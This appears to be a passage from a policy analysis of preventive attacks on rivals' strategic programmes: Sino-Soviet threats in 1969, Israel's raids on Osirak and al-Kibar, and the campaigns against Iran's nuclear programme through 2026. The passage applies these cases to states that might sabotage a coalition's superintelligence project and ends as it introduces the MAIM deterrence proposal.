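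Shevchenko also described an argument within the Soviet military. The defence minister, Andrei Grechko, wanted to remove the Chinese threat for good with unrestricted use of very large nuclear weapons. Nikolai Ogarkov, a senior officer, replied that this would mean world war. He added that a few bombs would not destroy a country of China's size and that the Chinese would go on fighting. This account should be treated with some caution, because *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict, 1969* (Burr, 2001) describes the memoir it comes from as controversial. But the CIA had a similar concern that China might respond with a long land war even to a conventional air strike, which the agency considered the Soviet Union's most attractive military option. The Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, made this threat directly to his Soviet counterpart, Alexei Kosygin, when they met at Beijing airport on 11 September.

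American officials disagreed about how likely an attack was. The State Department thought the chances were well below fifty-fifty and treated Davydov's question as a curiosity. Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, thought the Soviets would not ask such a thing lightly. The Nautilus Institute's *1969 CINCPAC China Assessment* (2000) reproduces the American Pacific Command's judgement that the Soviet troop build-up near the border might have been either a precaution against China or preparation for a strike.

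Chinese leaders took the threat much more seriously after 27 August, when the director of the CIA told the press about the soundings. They began emergency war preparations and soon agreed to the talks they had been putting off. Gerson concludes that the threats were probably meant to bring China to those talks. He finds no evidence that Soviet leaders seriously considered a nuclear strike, though they may have given more thought to a conventional one. Burr thinks that Davydov could have been trying to intimidate China, testing American reactions to a real plan, or both. Soviet leaders may never have come close to ordering an attack, so it is unclear whether they ever rejected one.

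According to a 2010 Chinese article, Nixon stopped the attack by preparing nuclear retaliation against more than 130 Soviet cities and bases. Gerson finds no support for this in the archives. American records show that officials chose to remain neutral, and one of Kissinger's staff suggested that a limited war might solve the problem of China's nuclear weapons.

The Soviet threats were dangerous even if they were a bluff. Chinese leaders came to suspect that the border talks were cover for a surprise attack. In mid-October they fled Beijing, and on 18 October China put its nuclear forces on full alert for the only time in its history. An excluded state that threatened a guardian project only to gain a share of control over it could cause similar fears.

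### What explains the restraint

These cases show that alarm at the top of a government is not enough to cause an attack. They cannot show that preventive war is rare when the stakes are high, because all three were selected for the absence of an attack, and Israel later bombed reactors in Iraq and Syria. The expected results also made restraint easier. American planners in 1950 expected a long war that could ruin Western Europe, and Ogarkov expected either a world war or an endless war in China. This fits Powell's model, in which a sufficiently destructive war is not worth fighting however fast power is shifting. The cases are much weaker evidence of how leaders would act if they believed that one low-risk, deniable operation could stop a rival's project.

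Another reading is that governments held back because they came to see the rival's bomb as tolerable. This fits the American decision on China fairly well, although the Soviet refusal and the coming election also mattered. It does not fit 1950, when Nitze's team expected a potentially disastrous shift in power and still rejected war. Kennedy's case is less clear, because he called a nuclear China intolerable and did not attack, but was still looking for a partner and a workable plan when he died.

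Restraint was therefore easier when officials believed the bomb was tolerable, but it did not depend on that belief. In both cases, the United States had another way to protect itself. Nitze's team proposed a rapid military build-up to postpone the date of greatest danger, and Robert Johnson relied on American nuclear superiority to keep China cautious. A Soviet or Chinese bomb did not stop the United States from building more of its own.

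A guardian's mandate would rule out that alternative, at least in AI. Excluded states might also have less time to calm down. Robert Johnson worked on his studies for about two years before the Chinese test, and they changed minds gradually. An intelligence explosion might be over before anyone could finish a comparable study.

Delay could also be more useful to an excluded state than it would have been to the United States in 1964. The United States already had thousands of nuclear weapons, so setting China back by four or five years would only have postponed the Chinese bomb. An excluded state with its own AI project a few months behind the leader could use a much shorter delay to catch up.

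## Israel's strikes on reactors in Iraq and Syria

Israel has twice carried out the kind of attack that American officials rejected in 1964. In June 1981 its aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad, and in September 2007 they destroyed a reactor that Syria was building at al-Kibar. Neither raid started a war. Analysts still disagree about whether the Osirak raid prevented an Iraqi bomb or brought one closer.

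### The raid on Osirak

A nuclear bomb needs either highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which forms when uranium is irradiated in a reactor. Iraq had signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which barred it from building a bomb and required it to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Dan Reiter's *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (2005) recounts how Iraq first asked France for a reactor that could have made enough plutonium for five to eight warheads a year. France instead agreed in 1975 to supply a research reactor that was much less suited to making plutonium. Saddam Hussein, then vice-president, still said publicly that the purchase was the first real step towards an Arab atomic weapon.

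Israel tried other methods before bombing Osirak. In 1977, according to Fuhrmann, it asked Iran about joint strikes on Iraq's nuclear sites, but Iran was not interested. In April 1979 Israeli agents set off explosions at a French plant, damaging the reactor cores before they could be shipped to Iraq. Iran bombed Osirak in September 1980, soon after Iraq invaded Iran, but caused only minor damage.

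Israel also tried diplomacy. Two days after the raid, the American ambassador, Samuel Lewis, described his talks with Prime Minister Menachem Begin in a cable, *Israeli Strike on Iraqi Nuclear Facility* (1981). In July 1980 Begin asked President Carter to do everything possible to stop further shipments of enriched uranium to Iraq. When Lewis brought a reassuring reply in August, Begin said Israel did not intend to rely on promises. Lewis later concluded that Israel had planned a strike for that autumn and called it off because the Iranian raid had delayed the reactor by frightening away the foreign technicians.

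The American and Israeli governments had much the same information. In December 1980 Lewis told Begin that the United States had no hard evidence that Iraq intended to build a bomb, but that Iraq's programme was larger than it seemed to need and would give it the option of building one. American and Israeli experts differed only slightly over when Iraq could explode a device. Begin attacked because he would not accept a risk that the Americans hoped to manage through diplomacy. The talks lapsed after the December meeting, as Carter was leaving office, and Lewis thought the lapse might have contributed to Begin's decision.

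Begin's timing depended on when the reactor would be fuelled and start running. The Israeli government's *Statement on the Bombing of the Iraqi Nuclear Facility* (1981) gave two expected start-up dates, early July and early September 1981. Bombing the reactor after start-up could have spread radioactive fallout over Baghdad, and the government said no Israeli leader could have ordered that. Lewis found this argument credible for anyone who accepted Begin's premise that an Iraqi weapons capability within one to three years was an unacceptable risk. He also suspected that Begin wanted to warn Syria and was thinking partly of the coming Israeli election.

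On 7 June eight F-16s destroyed the main reactor in less than two minutes. The strike killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Israel had chosen a Sunday hoping the foreign staff would be away, and it wrongly stated that no foreign expert had been hurt.

### Resolution 487 and the law on preventive force

On 19 June, all fifteen members of the UN Security Council, including the United States, condemned the attack. In *Resolution 487* (1981) they called it a clear violation of the UN Charter and cited Article 2(4), which forbids the use of force against another state's territorial integrity or political independence. They noted that Iraq had accepted inspections and that the IAEA was satisfied with them, whereas Israel had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They called on Israel to open its nuclear facilities to inspection and said Iraq was entitled to redress, but they imposed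 no sanctions.

The Charter preserves a right of self-defence if an armed attack occurs. Many lawyers extend this right to an attack that is clearly imminent, but few extend it to a danger that may appear years later. Defenders of the raid therefore tend to call it preemptive, as Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer notes in a policy brief for the Belfer Center, *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* (2011). That label is hard to justify, because Iraq had no bomb and its reactor had not started operating. An excluded state that bombed an unfinished guardian would have the same legal problem, even if its leaders sincerely believed they were defending themselves.

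Fuhrmann also cites Article 56 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which he describes as a ban on targeting nuclear plants. But among nuclear sites, the article covers only power stations where an attack could release dangerous forces and cause severe civilian losses, so it probably would not have protected a research reactor that had never run. Israel has also not joined the protocol.

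Condemnation of the raid did Israel little lasting harm. Begin said that the raid would be a precedent for every future Israeli government, a remark Monash Lens quotes in *Israel's attack on Iran*. His policy of denying weapons of mass destruction to states that seek Israel's elimination became known as the Begin doctrine. The Arms Control Association's *Osirak and Its Lessons for Iran Policy* describes how opinion moved from near-universal condemnation to admiration, before doubts returned. A government that studied this history might reasonably expect other states to forgive a successful strike.

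### The raid on al-Kibar

Syria was secretly building its reactor with North Korean help. In 2007, the Israeli prime minister, Ehud Olmert, asked President George W. Bush to bomb it. Bush thought the mission would be easy, but he refused because bombing a sovereign country without warning or an announced justification "would create severe blowback", as he wrote in a memoir that Fuhrmann quotes. American intelligence agencies were confident that the building was a reactor but much less confident that Syria had a weapons programme, because they had not found a plant for extracting plutonium.

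Israel attacked that September, before the reactor was operational, presumably because, as in 1981, a running reactor would have been far more dangerous to bomb. Syria bulldozed what was left, apparently to stop the IAEA from learning more, and denied that the site had been a reactor. Few foreign leaders condemned Israel.

Israel did not publicly acknowledge the raid until 2018. Its silence may have made it easier for Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, not to retaliate, because he could avoid admitting what he had lost. Begin, by contrast, had announced the Osirak raid and defended it as a matter of principle.

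### Whether the Osirak raid stopped an Iraqi bomb

Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, estimated in 2002 that the raid had delayed Iraq's nuclear programme by as much as fifteen years. Amos Yadlin, one of the pilots, wrote in 2025 that it had eliminated Saddam's nuclear ambitions. The Libertarian Institute disputes Yadlin's claim in *Lessons Unlearned from Israel's Bombing of Iraq's Osirak Reactor* (2025).

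These claims depend partly on how much plutonium Osirak could have made. Reiter collected several estimates, and the table adds how long it would take at each rate to produce 5 kg, roughly the minimum for a sophisticated bomb.

| Who made the estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to make 5 kg |
|---|---|---|
| CIA | 1 kg | 5 years |
| Iraq | 2 kg | 2.5 years |
| France | 4 kg | 15 months |
| Israel | 8 kg | 7.5 months |

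Iraq may not have been able to design such an efficient bomb, so it would probably have needed more than 5 kg. The CIA thought that surrounding the core with extra uranium could raise output to 10 kg a year, but that Iraq would have struggled to hide this from the French or the IAEA.

Iraq would have had trouble keeping production secret at any of these rates. Reiter reports that making enough plutonium for one bomb would have required about 1,200 separate movements of highly radioactive rods in and out of the reactor pool. French technicians were on site continuously, and France could have cut off the fuel if they had seen anything suspicious.

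Iraq might instead have used the fuel itself, since France had already delivered about 12 kg of highly enriched uranium. But according to The Independent's *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor* (2021), declassified American documents show that France had secretly taken precautions, including irradiating the fuel in advance. That would have made it much harder to handle and divert. It is unclear whether anyone told Israel about these precautions, according to Shafaq News's *Israeli Attack on Iraq's Osirak 1981*.

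Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, uses new Iraqi sources to argue that the raid set off a covert weapons programme that had not existed before, but also left Iraq with a slower and harder technical route to a bomb. In her Belfer Center brief, she adds that Iraq had wanted Osirak for the know-how it would need if it later acquired a better, uninspected reactor.

Saddam reacted quickly. In September 1981 he brought back Jafar Dhia Jafar, a leading physicist he had imprisoned in 1979, to work on the bomb and eventually run the programme. Jafar persuaded Saddam to stay in the Non-Proliferation Treaty because membership would let Iraq learn how to deceive the inspectors. The KGB taught the Iraqis how to disguise and disperse their facilities. Reiter writes that the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. These figures are rough at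 best. They come from Jafar and from Khidhir Hamza, another Iraqi scientist, whom a former weapons inspector accused of exaggerating his experiences.

The new programme concentrated on enriching uranium. By August 1990 it had one working centrifuge (a machine that spins uranium gas to separate out the isotope needed for a bomb) and plans for 1,000 more. Jafar expected to have enough uranium for a bomb by 1993 or 1994. Then Iraq invaded Kuwait, and the 1991 war and subsequent inspections ended the programme. Braut-Hegghammer (2016) writes in *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb* that without the invasion, Iraq would most likely have had nuclear weapons by the mid-1990s.

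Reiter considers Jeremy Tamsett's defence of the raid the best argued. Tamsett thinks the raid worked, because Iraq still had no bomb in 1991. In his view, losing the reactor forced Iraq to switch from plutonium to uranium enrichment, which it never mastered. But he assumed that Osirak could have made 25 kg of plutonium a year, about three times the Israeli estimate. Reiter replies that inspections would have blocked the plutonium route anyway. He adds that by 1991 Iraqi scientists had not solved several problems of bomb design, which would have held them up whichever material they used.

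Reiter is probably right that Osirak would not have given Iraq a bomb in the 1980s. It is harder to show that the raid caused the later programme. According to Hamza's memoir, Saddam ordered his scientists to build a weapon in December 1979, before the raid, and Iraqi records discussed in *Saddam, Israel, and the Bomb* show that he wanted one as leverage against Israel. Iraqi scientists also have an obvious reason to describe their work before 1981 as harmless. Saddam might well have started a serious secret programme eventually without the raid, especially during a long war with Iran. The raid probably made him start sooner, and it gave him a strong reason to hide the work.

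Foreign technicians had worked inside Osirak every day, but outsiders knew little about the programme that replaced it. A state that attacked an AI project could likewise be unable to see what the builders did next. A coalition that rebuilt a guardian after an attack would probably choose less visible sites and might end any inspections it had allowed.

### Why Syria did not rebuild

Braut-Hegghammer's Belfer Center brief offers a general explanation for why Syria, unlike Iraq, did not rebuild its nuclear programme. A state with very little nuclear infrastructure may find rebuilding too expensive and suppliers unwilling to sell it what it needs. A state that has mastered most of the technology can rebuild faster and has officials and scientists with a stake in continuing. Syria, which had relied on North Korea for its reactor, was close to the first type. Braut-Hegghammer judged in 2016 that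 Assad was unlikely to revive the programme successfully, because dictators who rule weak states through personal power tend to lack the institutions to manage such a project.

The civil war that began in 2011 then made rebuilding much harder. We can only guess how much each of these factors mattered, since Assad never admitted having a weapons programme. INSS, an Israeli research institute, argues in *The Begin Doctrine* that the two raids delayed both programmes for much longer than the technical damage alone would have. The delays were that long, but in each country a war that Israel did not start prolonged them.

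### What predicts an attack, and whether attacks work

Two successful raids are a small sample. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, examined the wider record from 1941 to 2000. They collected all known cases in which a state attacked the nuclear facilities of a state without nuclear weapons, including wartime attacks such as the Allied raids on a Norwegian plant that supplied Germany's nuclear programme. They also included cases in which governments seriously considered an attack but decided against it, and tested statistically which circumstances made either outcome more likely.

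In Fuhrmann and Kreps's analysis, a history of violent conflict between the two states was a strong predictor. Its coefficient was 2.845 with a standard error of 1.006, and a later team got the same result when it reran the analysis on the original data. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.9 to 4.8, so the direction of the effect is much clearer than its size. States were also much more likely to consider attacking authoritarian countries than democracies. The raid on al-Kibar, which came after the period covered by the data, fits both patterns, since Syria was a dictatorship that had fought Israel in 1967 and 1973. But the raid is not an independent test, because it prompted the research.

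In an earlier version of the study, Fuhrmann and Kreps found that the prospect of retaliation or international condemnation did not deter attacks. States would accept serious consequences if they felt threatened enough. This seems to conflict with individual cases, such as the American decision not to attack China in 1964 and Bush's refusal to bomb Syria, but leaders may give the consequences more weight when they feel less threatened, as Bush probably did compared with Olmert. The finding also provides little evidence about whether nuclear retaliation would deter attacks, because the targets in the main study had no nuclear weapons.

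A coalition of democracies building a guardian would be an unusual target by these measures, but that may not protect it. Fuhrmann and Kreps think regime type matters because leaders expect dictators to behave more aggressively once they have the bomb. An excluded state might fear an American-led coalition just as much.

Fuhrmann and Kreps also studied whether attacks slow proliferation. In their summary, *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (2012), they report that some attacks hindered the target's ability to build a bomb, but only under favourable conditions. In 1991 the United States and its allies did limited damage to Iraq's programme because they did not know that some of its facilities existed or where they were. Indirect effects sometimes helped the attacker more than the direct damage did. After the Osirak raid, for example, France refused to go on helping Iraq's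 nuclear programme.

### What made both strikes feasible

Iraq and Syria had each concentrated their nuclear programme in one main facility, which they relied on foreign help to build. Israel knew where both facilities were. When Fuhrmann and Kreps wrote in 2012, they could count only these two peacetime strikes, because the attacks on Iran's much more dispersed programme came later. A guardian project would probably be more like Iran's programme, since its computing would be spread over several large data centres and its members could make or buy replacement chips.

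Neither Iraq nor Syria could retaliate effectively. Iraq was already fighting Iran in 1981 and had no nuclear weapons. Libya wanted to answer the Osirak raid by attacking Dimona, Israel's main nuclear site, but Fuhrmann reports that neither Iraq nor the Soviet Union showed much interest in helping. Iraq fired missiles at Dimona ten years later, during the Gulf War, but they landed nowhere near it. A coalition of rich states, by contrast, would almost certainly include at least one nuclear-armed state.

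Israel also had a fairly clear deadline in 1981. A reactor cannot start without fuel, and foreign governments could track its shipments, so Israeli leaders could wait for diplomacy to fail and still attack in time. An excluded state watching a guardian project would probably have no such deadline.

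## Sabotage and strikes against Iran's nuclear programme

Foreign governments have attacked Iran's nuclear programme for longer, and in more ways, than any other. The attacks began with malware and assassinations and had led to open war by 2026. Unlike Iraq in 1981 or Syria in 2007, Iran had several nuclear plants, some underground, and could build its own centrifuges. That makes Iran's programme a closer match for a guardian project than theirs, except that Iran had no nuclear weapons.

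### The covert campaign

Stuxnet was malware meant to damage the centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's largest enrichment site, without revealing that anyone had attacked them. A Belarusian security company discovered it in June 2010, after it had spread to computers elsewhere. Neither the United States nor Israel has formally admitted responsibility, but American officials told reporters it was a joint operation, intended partly to convince Israel that it did not need to bomb Iran.

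Outside analysts inferred from IAEA reports that Iran had replaced about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges around the end of 2009. Officials in the Obama administration estimated that the attack had delayed the programme by 18 months to two years. Sceptics pointed out that Natanz kept producing enriched uranium throughout 2010, and by 2013 Iran had installed about twice as many centrifuges as it had before the attack.

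Between 2010 and 2012, assassins killed four Iranian scientists and engineers with links to the programme. A fifth, Fereydoon Abbasi, survived a bombing and was running Iran's atomic energy organization three months later. The killings may have frightened off recruits, but outsiders can hardly estimate how long they delayed the programme. In November 2020 assassins killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, who had led the weapons effort that Iran halted in 2003. Within days Iran's parliament passed a law that required enrichment to 20% and would restrict inspections unless foreign governments lifted sanctions.

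Sabotage at Natanz caused more measurable damage. In July 2020 an explosion wrecked a building where Iran assembled advanced centrifuges, and intelligence officials thought recovery might take up to two years. Iran decided to build the replacement inside a nearby mountain. In April 2021 another attack cut the power and damaged many centrifuges, and officials estimated that Iran would need at least nine months to restore production. Within a week Iran was enriching uranium to 60% for the first time, and President Hassan Rouhani called this an answer to the attack.

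The highest of these estimates add up to nearly five years of delay, yet the programme kept growing. In late 2021, Albright, Burkhard and Stricker (2021), in *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report*, described rapid nuclear advances and a shrinking ability to detect diversion to secret sites. Three years later, under the same title, Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso (2024) found that Iran's capacity to make weapons-grade uranium had risen again in a single quarter. Estimates of delay usually describe how long a damaged plant will take to recover. They are a poor guide to when a country could have a bomb, because it may find another route or enrich to a higher level with the machines it has left.

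It is hard to say how far Iran would have got without the sabotage. The covert campaign may have helped to postpone an Israeli attack until diplomats could negotiate the 2015 nuclear agreement, which capped enrichment at 3.67%. The United States left that agreement in 2018, and much of Iran's later expansion was a response to the withdrawal and the sanctions that followed. But the attackers eventually decided that covert action could not substitute for open attack. It had given them more time to decide whether to attack openly, at a low risk of war, but they still faced that choice in 2025, against a much larger programme.

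### The strikes of June 2025

Israel had begun to attack openly before then. In October 2024 it destroyed Taleghan 2, a building in the Parchin military complex, after signs that Iran had resumed research on explosives for a bomb. According to *Disruption or Dismantlement*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, American officials still maintained that Iran had not restarted its weapons work. But the public American threat assessment had quietly dropped a sentence to that effect.

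On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its inspection agreement. Iran told the agency the same day that it had a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors arranged to visit it on 13 June. Israel attacked that morning, two days before a planned round of talks between Iran and the United States. On 22 June American forces struck Natanz, Isfahan and Fordow, an enrichment plant deep inside a mountain. Iran fired missiles at Israel and at an American base in Qatar, and the fighting ended after twelve days.

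The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group led by the former weapons inspector David Albright, concluded that the strikes had destroyed or disabled nearly 22,000 centrifuges, all that Iran had installed at its three known enrichment plants. Iran International reported the finding in *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025). Israel says it also killed at least 14 nuclear scientists.

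Estimates of the delay ranged from a few months to many years. The earliest in the table is from a leaked American assessment, reported in NPR's *Early intel assessment says Iran's nuclear program was only set back* (2025). The next four are from the Arms Control Association's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program*. The independent estimate is from CSIS's *Disentangling the Five Key Questions on Iran's Nuclear Program*, and the last row is from Arab News' *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say* (2026).

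| Who made the estimate | What it measured | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Early US intelligence assessment | Setback to the programme | A few months |
| Tulsi Gabbard, US intelligence director | Time to rebuild the three main sites | Years |
| Israel Atomic Energy Commission | Setback to Iran's ability to build weapons | Many years |
| Pentagon | Setback to the programme | One to two years |
| Rafael Grossi, head of the IAEA | Time to resume some enrichment | Months |
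| James Acton and Jeffrey Lewis, independent analysts | Time in which Iran could build a weapon | A year |
| US intelligence agencies, after further study | Time to build a weapon | 9 to 12 months, up from 3 to 6 |

Some of these figures are compatible, because Iran could need years to rebuild three industrial plants but only months to run a few surviving centrifuges. The main dispute is over how soon it could have a weapon. The later intelligence estimate, which implies a delay of about six months, is probably the most useful because analysts had more time and considered the whole route to a bomb. CSIS warns against dismissing Israel's view, since Israeli intelligence has thoroughly penetrated Iranian institutions, and the director of the CIA reportedly agreed with it. But the Israeli and American governments had an interest in calling their own operation a success.

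The intelligence figure is the time Iran would need to build a bomb after deciding to do so. An estimate of 9 to 12 months in July 2025 therefore did not mean that Iran would have a weapon by the following summer.

### What survived

The estimates are short mainly because of Iran's stockpile of enriched uranium. In *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), the IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60% on the day Israel attacked. This contains about 265 kg of the isotope needed for a bomb. The agency counts 25 kg of this isotope as roughly enough for one weapon, which gives the common figure of ten bombs.

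Enrichment takes less work as purity rises, because each step has less unwanted uranium to remove. Uranium at 60% has already had about 99% of the work needed to reach weapons grade. Iran lost nearly 22,000 centrifuges, but a few hundred could finish enough of this uranium for one bomb in weeks. Destroying almost all of Iran's enrichment capacity therefore did much less to delay a bomb than it would have ten years earlier, when Iran had no uranium at this level.

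Nobody outside Iran knows where all of the uranium is. The IAEA believes that about half was in tunnels at Isfahan, which seem to have escaped serious damage. The National's *Iran's uranium stockpile likely intact in Isfahan, IAEA's Grossi says* (2026) reports that the agency also tracked a convoy carrying what it thought was a substantial amount away from Fordow shortly before the war. Iran had warned the agency that it would move its nuclear material if attacked. Arms Control Association's *The U.S. War on Iran* notes that more than a week passed between Israel's first strikes and the American strike on Fordow, which gave Iran time to move more.

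Iran may also have centrifuges that inspectors have not counted. In February 2021 inspectors lost access to the workshops that made centrifuges, when Iran carried out the law it had passed after Fakhrizadeh's death. They have not seen the new enrichment plant at Isfahan either, though they probably would have if Israel had attacked a day or two later. In November 2026 the IAEA still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it held any nuclear material, as Reuters reported in *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Satellite images from November 2025 in NPR's *War can't entirely eliminate Iran's nuclear program* (2026) show that tunnelling continued at the mountain near Natanz.

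The loss of expertise is harder to assess. Albright argues that bombing cannot remove knowledge but can destroy practical know-how, and that the killing of leading scientists has made it much less certain that an Iranian bomb would work. This seems right for the last stages of building a weapon, where only a few people may have the relevant experience. It is less convincing for enrichment, which had employed many Iranians for two decades.

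### What inspectors could no longer see

*Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* (Rauf, 2025) argues that the strikes badly damaged international verification as well as the programme. The inspectors left Iran for their own safety, and on 2 July 2025 Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with them.

Inspectors regained some access for a while. In September Iran and the IAEA agreed on inspection procedures, and by late February 2026 inspectors had visited 12 of the 13 undamaged facilities at least once. They had not visited any of the bombed ones, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026). The next attack came the day after the agency issued that report. Since then inspectors have visited only the nuclear power plant at Bushehr.

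The IAEA normally checks highly enriched uranium every month. By November 2026 it had not been able to check Iran's for 17 months, and it reported that it could not rule out diversion to military use. Before the strikes, foreign governments knew to within a few kilograms how much of this uranium Iran had, but they now rely on satellite images and spies.

### The war of 2026

The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, two days after a round of talks in Geneva and shortly before technical discussions planned for Vienna. This campaign was much broader, and CSIS's *Operation Epic Fury and the Remnants of Iran's Nuclear Program* lists Iran's leadership, military installations, missile factories and what remained of the nuclear programme among the targets. The first attacks killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei.

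The nuclear strikes mainly targeted weaponization, meaning the design, testing and production of bomb parts. One target was Min Zadai, a partly underground complex that may have played a key role in Iran's recovery from the previous summer's strikes, according to The Jerusalem Post (2026). Another was Taleghan 2, which Israel had already destroyed in 2024. Attacks on 27 March also put a heavy-water plant at Khondab out of operation and, by Iran's account, hit a uranium-processing plant at Ardakan (American Nuclear Society, *IAEA provides updates on Iran nuclear facilities*). One strike destroyed a structure about 350 metres from the working reactor at Bushehr.

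Analysts disagree about how much this achieved. In early May, American intelligence agencies thought that Iran could build a weapon in 9 to 12 months, the same as before the war. A few days later, Albright's institute counted at least six destroyed nuclear-related sites and judged that Iran would probably fail to complete a weapon even in one to two years (Vilches Arguello, 2026, *US, Israel Cripple Iran's Nuclear Weaponization Work, New Report Shows*).

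Both could be partly right. The American figure is probably an estimate of how fast Iran could go if most things went well, and most of the uranium it would need had survived. The institute gave more weight to the loss of specialized equipment and people, which makes failure more likely. Satellite images can show that a laboratory was ruined but not whether Iran had moved its contents, which is a reason for some caution about the institute's conclusion. In June the IAEA made no major changes to its assessment, according to Reuters' *First IAEA report on Iran's nuclear programme since February shows little change* (2026).

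A truce began on 7 April, and a memorandum of understanding followed in June. The Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026) treats the memorandum as the end of the war. But *Trump and Tehran gamble on time as Iran war stalemate deepens* (Nakhoul and Irish, 2026) describes a conflict still in stalemate in mid-November, with officials warning that fighting could resume. On 12 November President Trump said that the United States did not need a deal. The next day the IAEA reported regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, which it had also seen in February. Iran may be moving uranium, but the images don't show whether it is.

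### Whether repeated attack can hold a programme down

There is some evidence that it can. Five months after the first campaign, the Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* reported little significant activity at the three main sites. In May 2026 the institute still found no sign that Iran had resumed enrichment. The strikes on Min Zadai also suggest that Israel could find at least some of the work Iran had moved elsewhere.

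But a programme can remain stalled because its government has chosen to wait. If a campaign like that of June 2025 adds about six months of delay, an attacker facing a government rushing to build a bomb would have to repeat it every six months to keep the bomb equally far away. The second campaign came eight months after the first and, by the American estimate, added no delay. Iran's restraint may therefore explain the lack of progress better than the bombing does.

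Attacks also get harder to repeat. The first campaign destroyed the large, visible plants, and analysts told Reuters that the attackers had few major nuclear targets left that they could destroy easily and safely. American bombs probably cannot reach the deepest tunnels, so officials considered sending troops to seize the uranium. The Associated Press reports in *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) that the United States is also offering up to $20 million for information about the programme, which suggests that it does not know everything it needs to.

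The consequences for the attacker also grew worse. In 2026 Iran choked off traffic through the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried about a fifth of the world's oil, and attacked data centres in the Gulf. Vice President JD Vance blamed the war for his party's losses in the November midterm elections. Trump said he would do it again, but his successors might not. A policy of attacking indefinitely works only if every future government agrees to it, and 17 months is far too short to test whether they would.

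### Whether attack hardens the target

The evidence that attacks led Iran to end cooperation with inspectors is much stronger than the evidence that they hardened its resolve. Iran restricted inspections after the killing of Fakhrizadeh, suspended cooperation after the strikes of June 2025 and allowed even less access after those of February 2026. It also has a plausible security reason to limit access. In a statement that The Jerusalem Post quotes in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, Iran said it had no guarantee that the United States would not use inspectors' findings to plan further attacks.

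Still, Iran was reluctant to cooperate with inspectors even before it was bombed. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on Iran, points out that the board's June 2025 resolution accused Iran of years of obstruction, including cleaning up suspect locations before inspectors arrived. The September 2025 inspection agreement also did not collapse because of a new attack. Iran said it would suspend the agreement after UN sanctions returned that month, according to Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* (2025), and formally ended it on 20 November, the day the IAEA's board passed another critical resolution.

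Other governments have mostly held Iran responsible for the lack of access. The Security Council condemned Israel after the Osirak raid. In September 2026, however, the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Council for the first time in 20 years, as Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* reports. France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States introduced the resolution, and thirteen other countries co-sponsored it, according to the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026). An attacker might reasonably expect its target to receive some of the blame if inspections break down.

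The effect of attacks on Iran's resolve is much harder to judge. The best evidence that they harden it is Iran's decision to enrich to 60% in April 2021, though Iran was also entering negotiations and wanted something to bargain with. That decision created the stockpile that later survived two bombing campaigns, so the sabotage may have left Iran closer to a bomb. After the open strikes, Iran did not leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it still says it will resume inspections when conditions permit. There is no public proof that its leaders have decided to build a weapon. According to a study by Israel's Begin-Sadat Center (summarized in The Washington Times, 2025), the strikes caused an "appreciable delay" but might also have accelerated secret weapons work. Inspectors cannot see the places where such work would happen, so the lack of evidence is not very reassuring.

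### How far the case applies to a nuclear-armed target

Iran shows that a state without nuclear weapons cannot count on the threat of conventional retaliation to protect it. The United States and Israel attacked even though Iran's missiles and its ability to close the Strait of Hormuz were well known. American intelligence agencies also held at the time that Iran had not resumed building a bomb. An excluded state might likewise attack an AI project because of what the project could become.

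The case cannot show whether the attackers would have gone so far if Iran could have destroyed Tel Aviv or Washington in reply. Repeated bombing is the tactic least likely to carry over to an AI project, because it relied on months of access to Iranian airspace and on the attackers' confidence that they could survive whatever Iran did next. Covert sabotage is more likely to carry over, since an attacker can hope to avoid blame. But Iran responded to Stuxnet and the assassinations with restraint because it was weaker and had good reason to avoid a war. A nuclear-armed coalition would have less to fear from escalation and might respond much more forcefully.

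The technical lesson depends less on who has nuclear weapons. The attackers destroyed Iran's centrifuges much more easily than the enriched uranium those centrifuges had already produced. An AI project's closest equivalent to that uranium is a trained model, which its owners can copy to as many places as they like.

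## Mutual Assured AI Malfunction: deterrence by threatened sabotage

The governments that attacked Iran had no agreed rules about what would provoke an attack or end one. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes something closer to such rules for AI. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then running the data company Scale AI. They expect rivals to sabotage any state's bid for AI dominance, and they want governments to turn that expectation into a system of deterrence. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear stand-off in which an attacker can expect to be destroyed in return.

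A guardian superintelligence is the kind of project that MAIM would prevent, however protective its mandate, unless the rivals had agreed to it.

### Why rivals would not sit still

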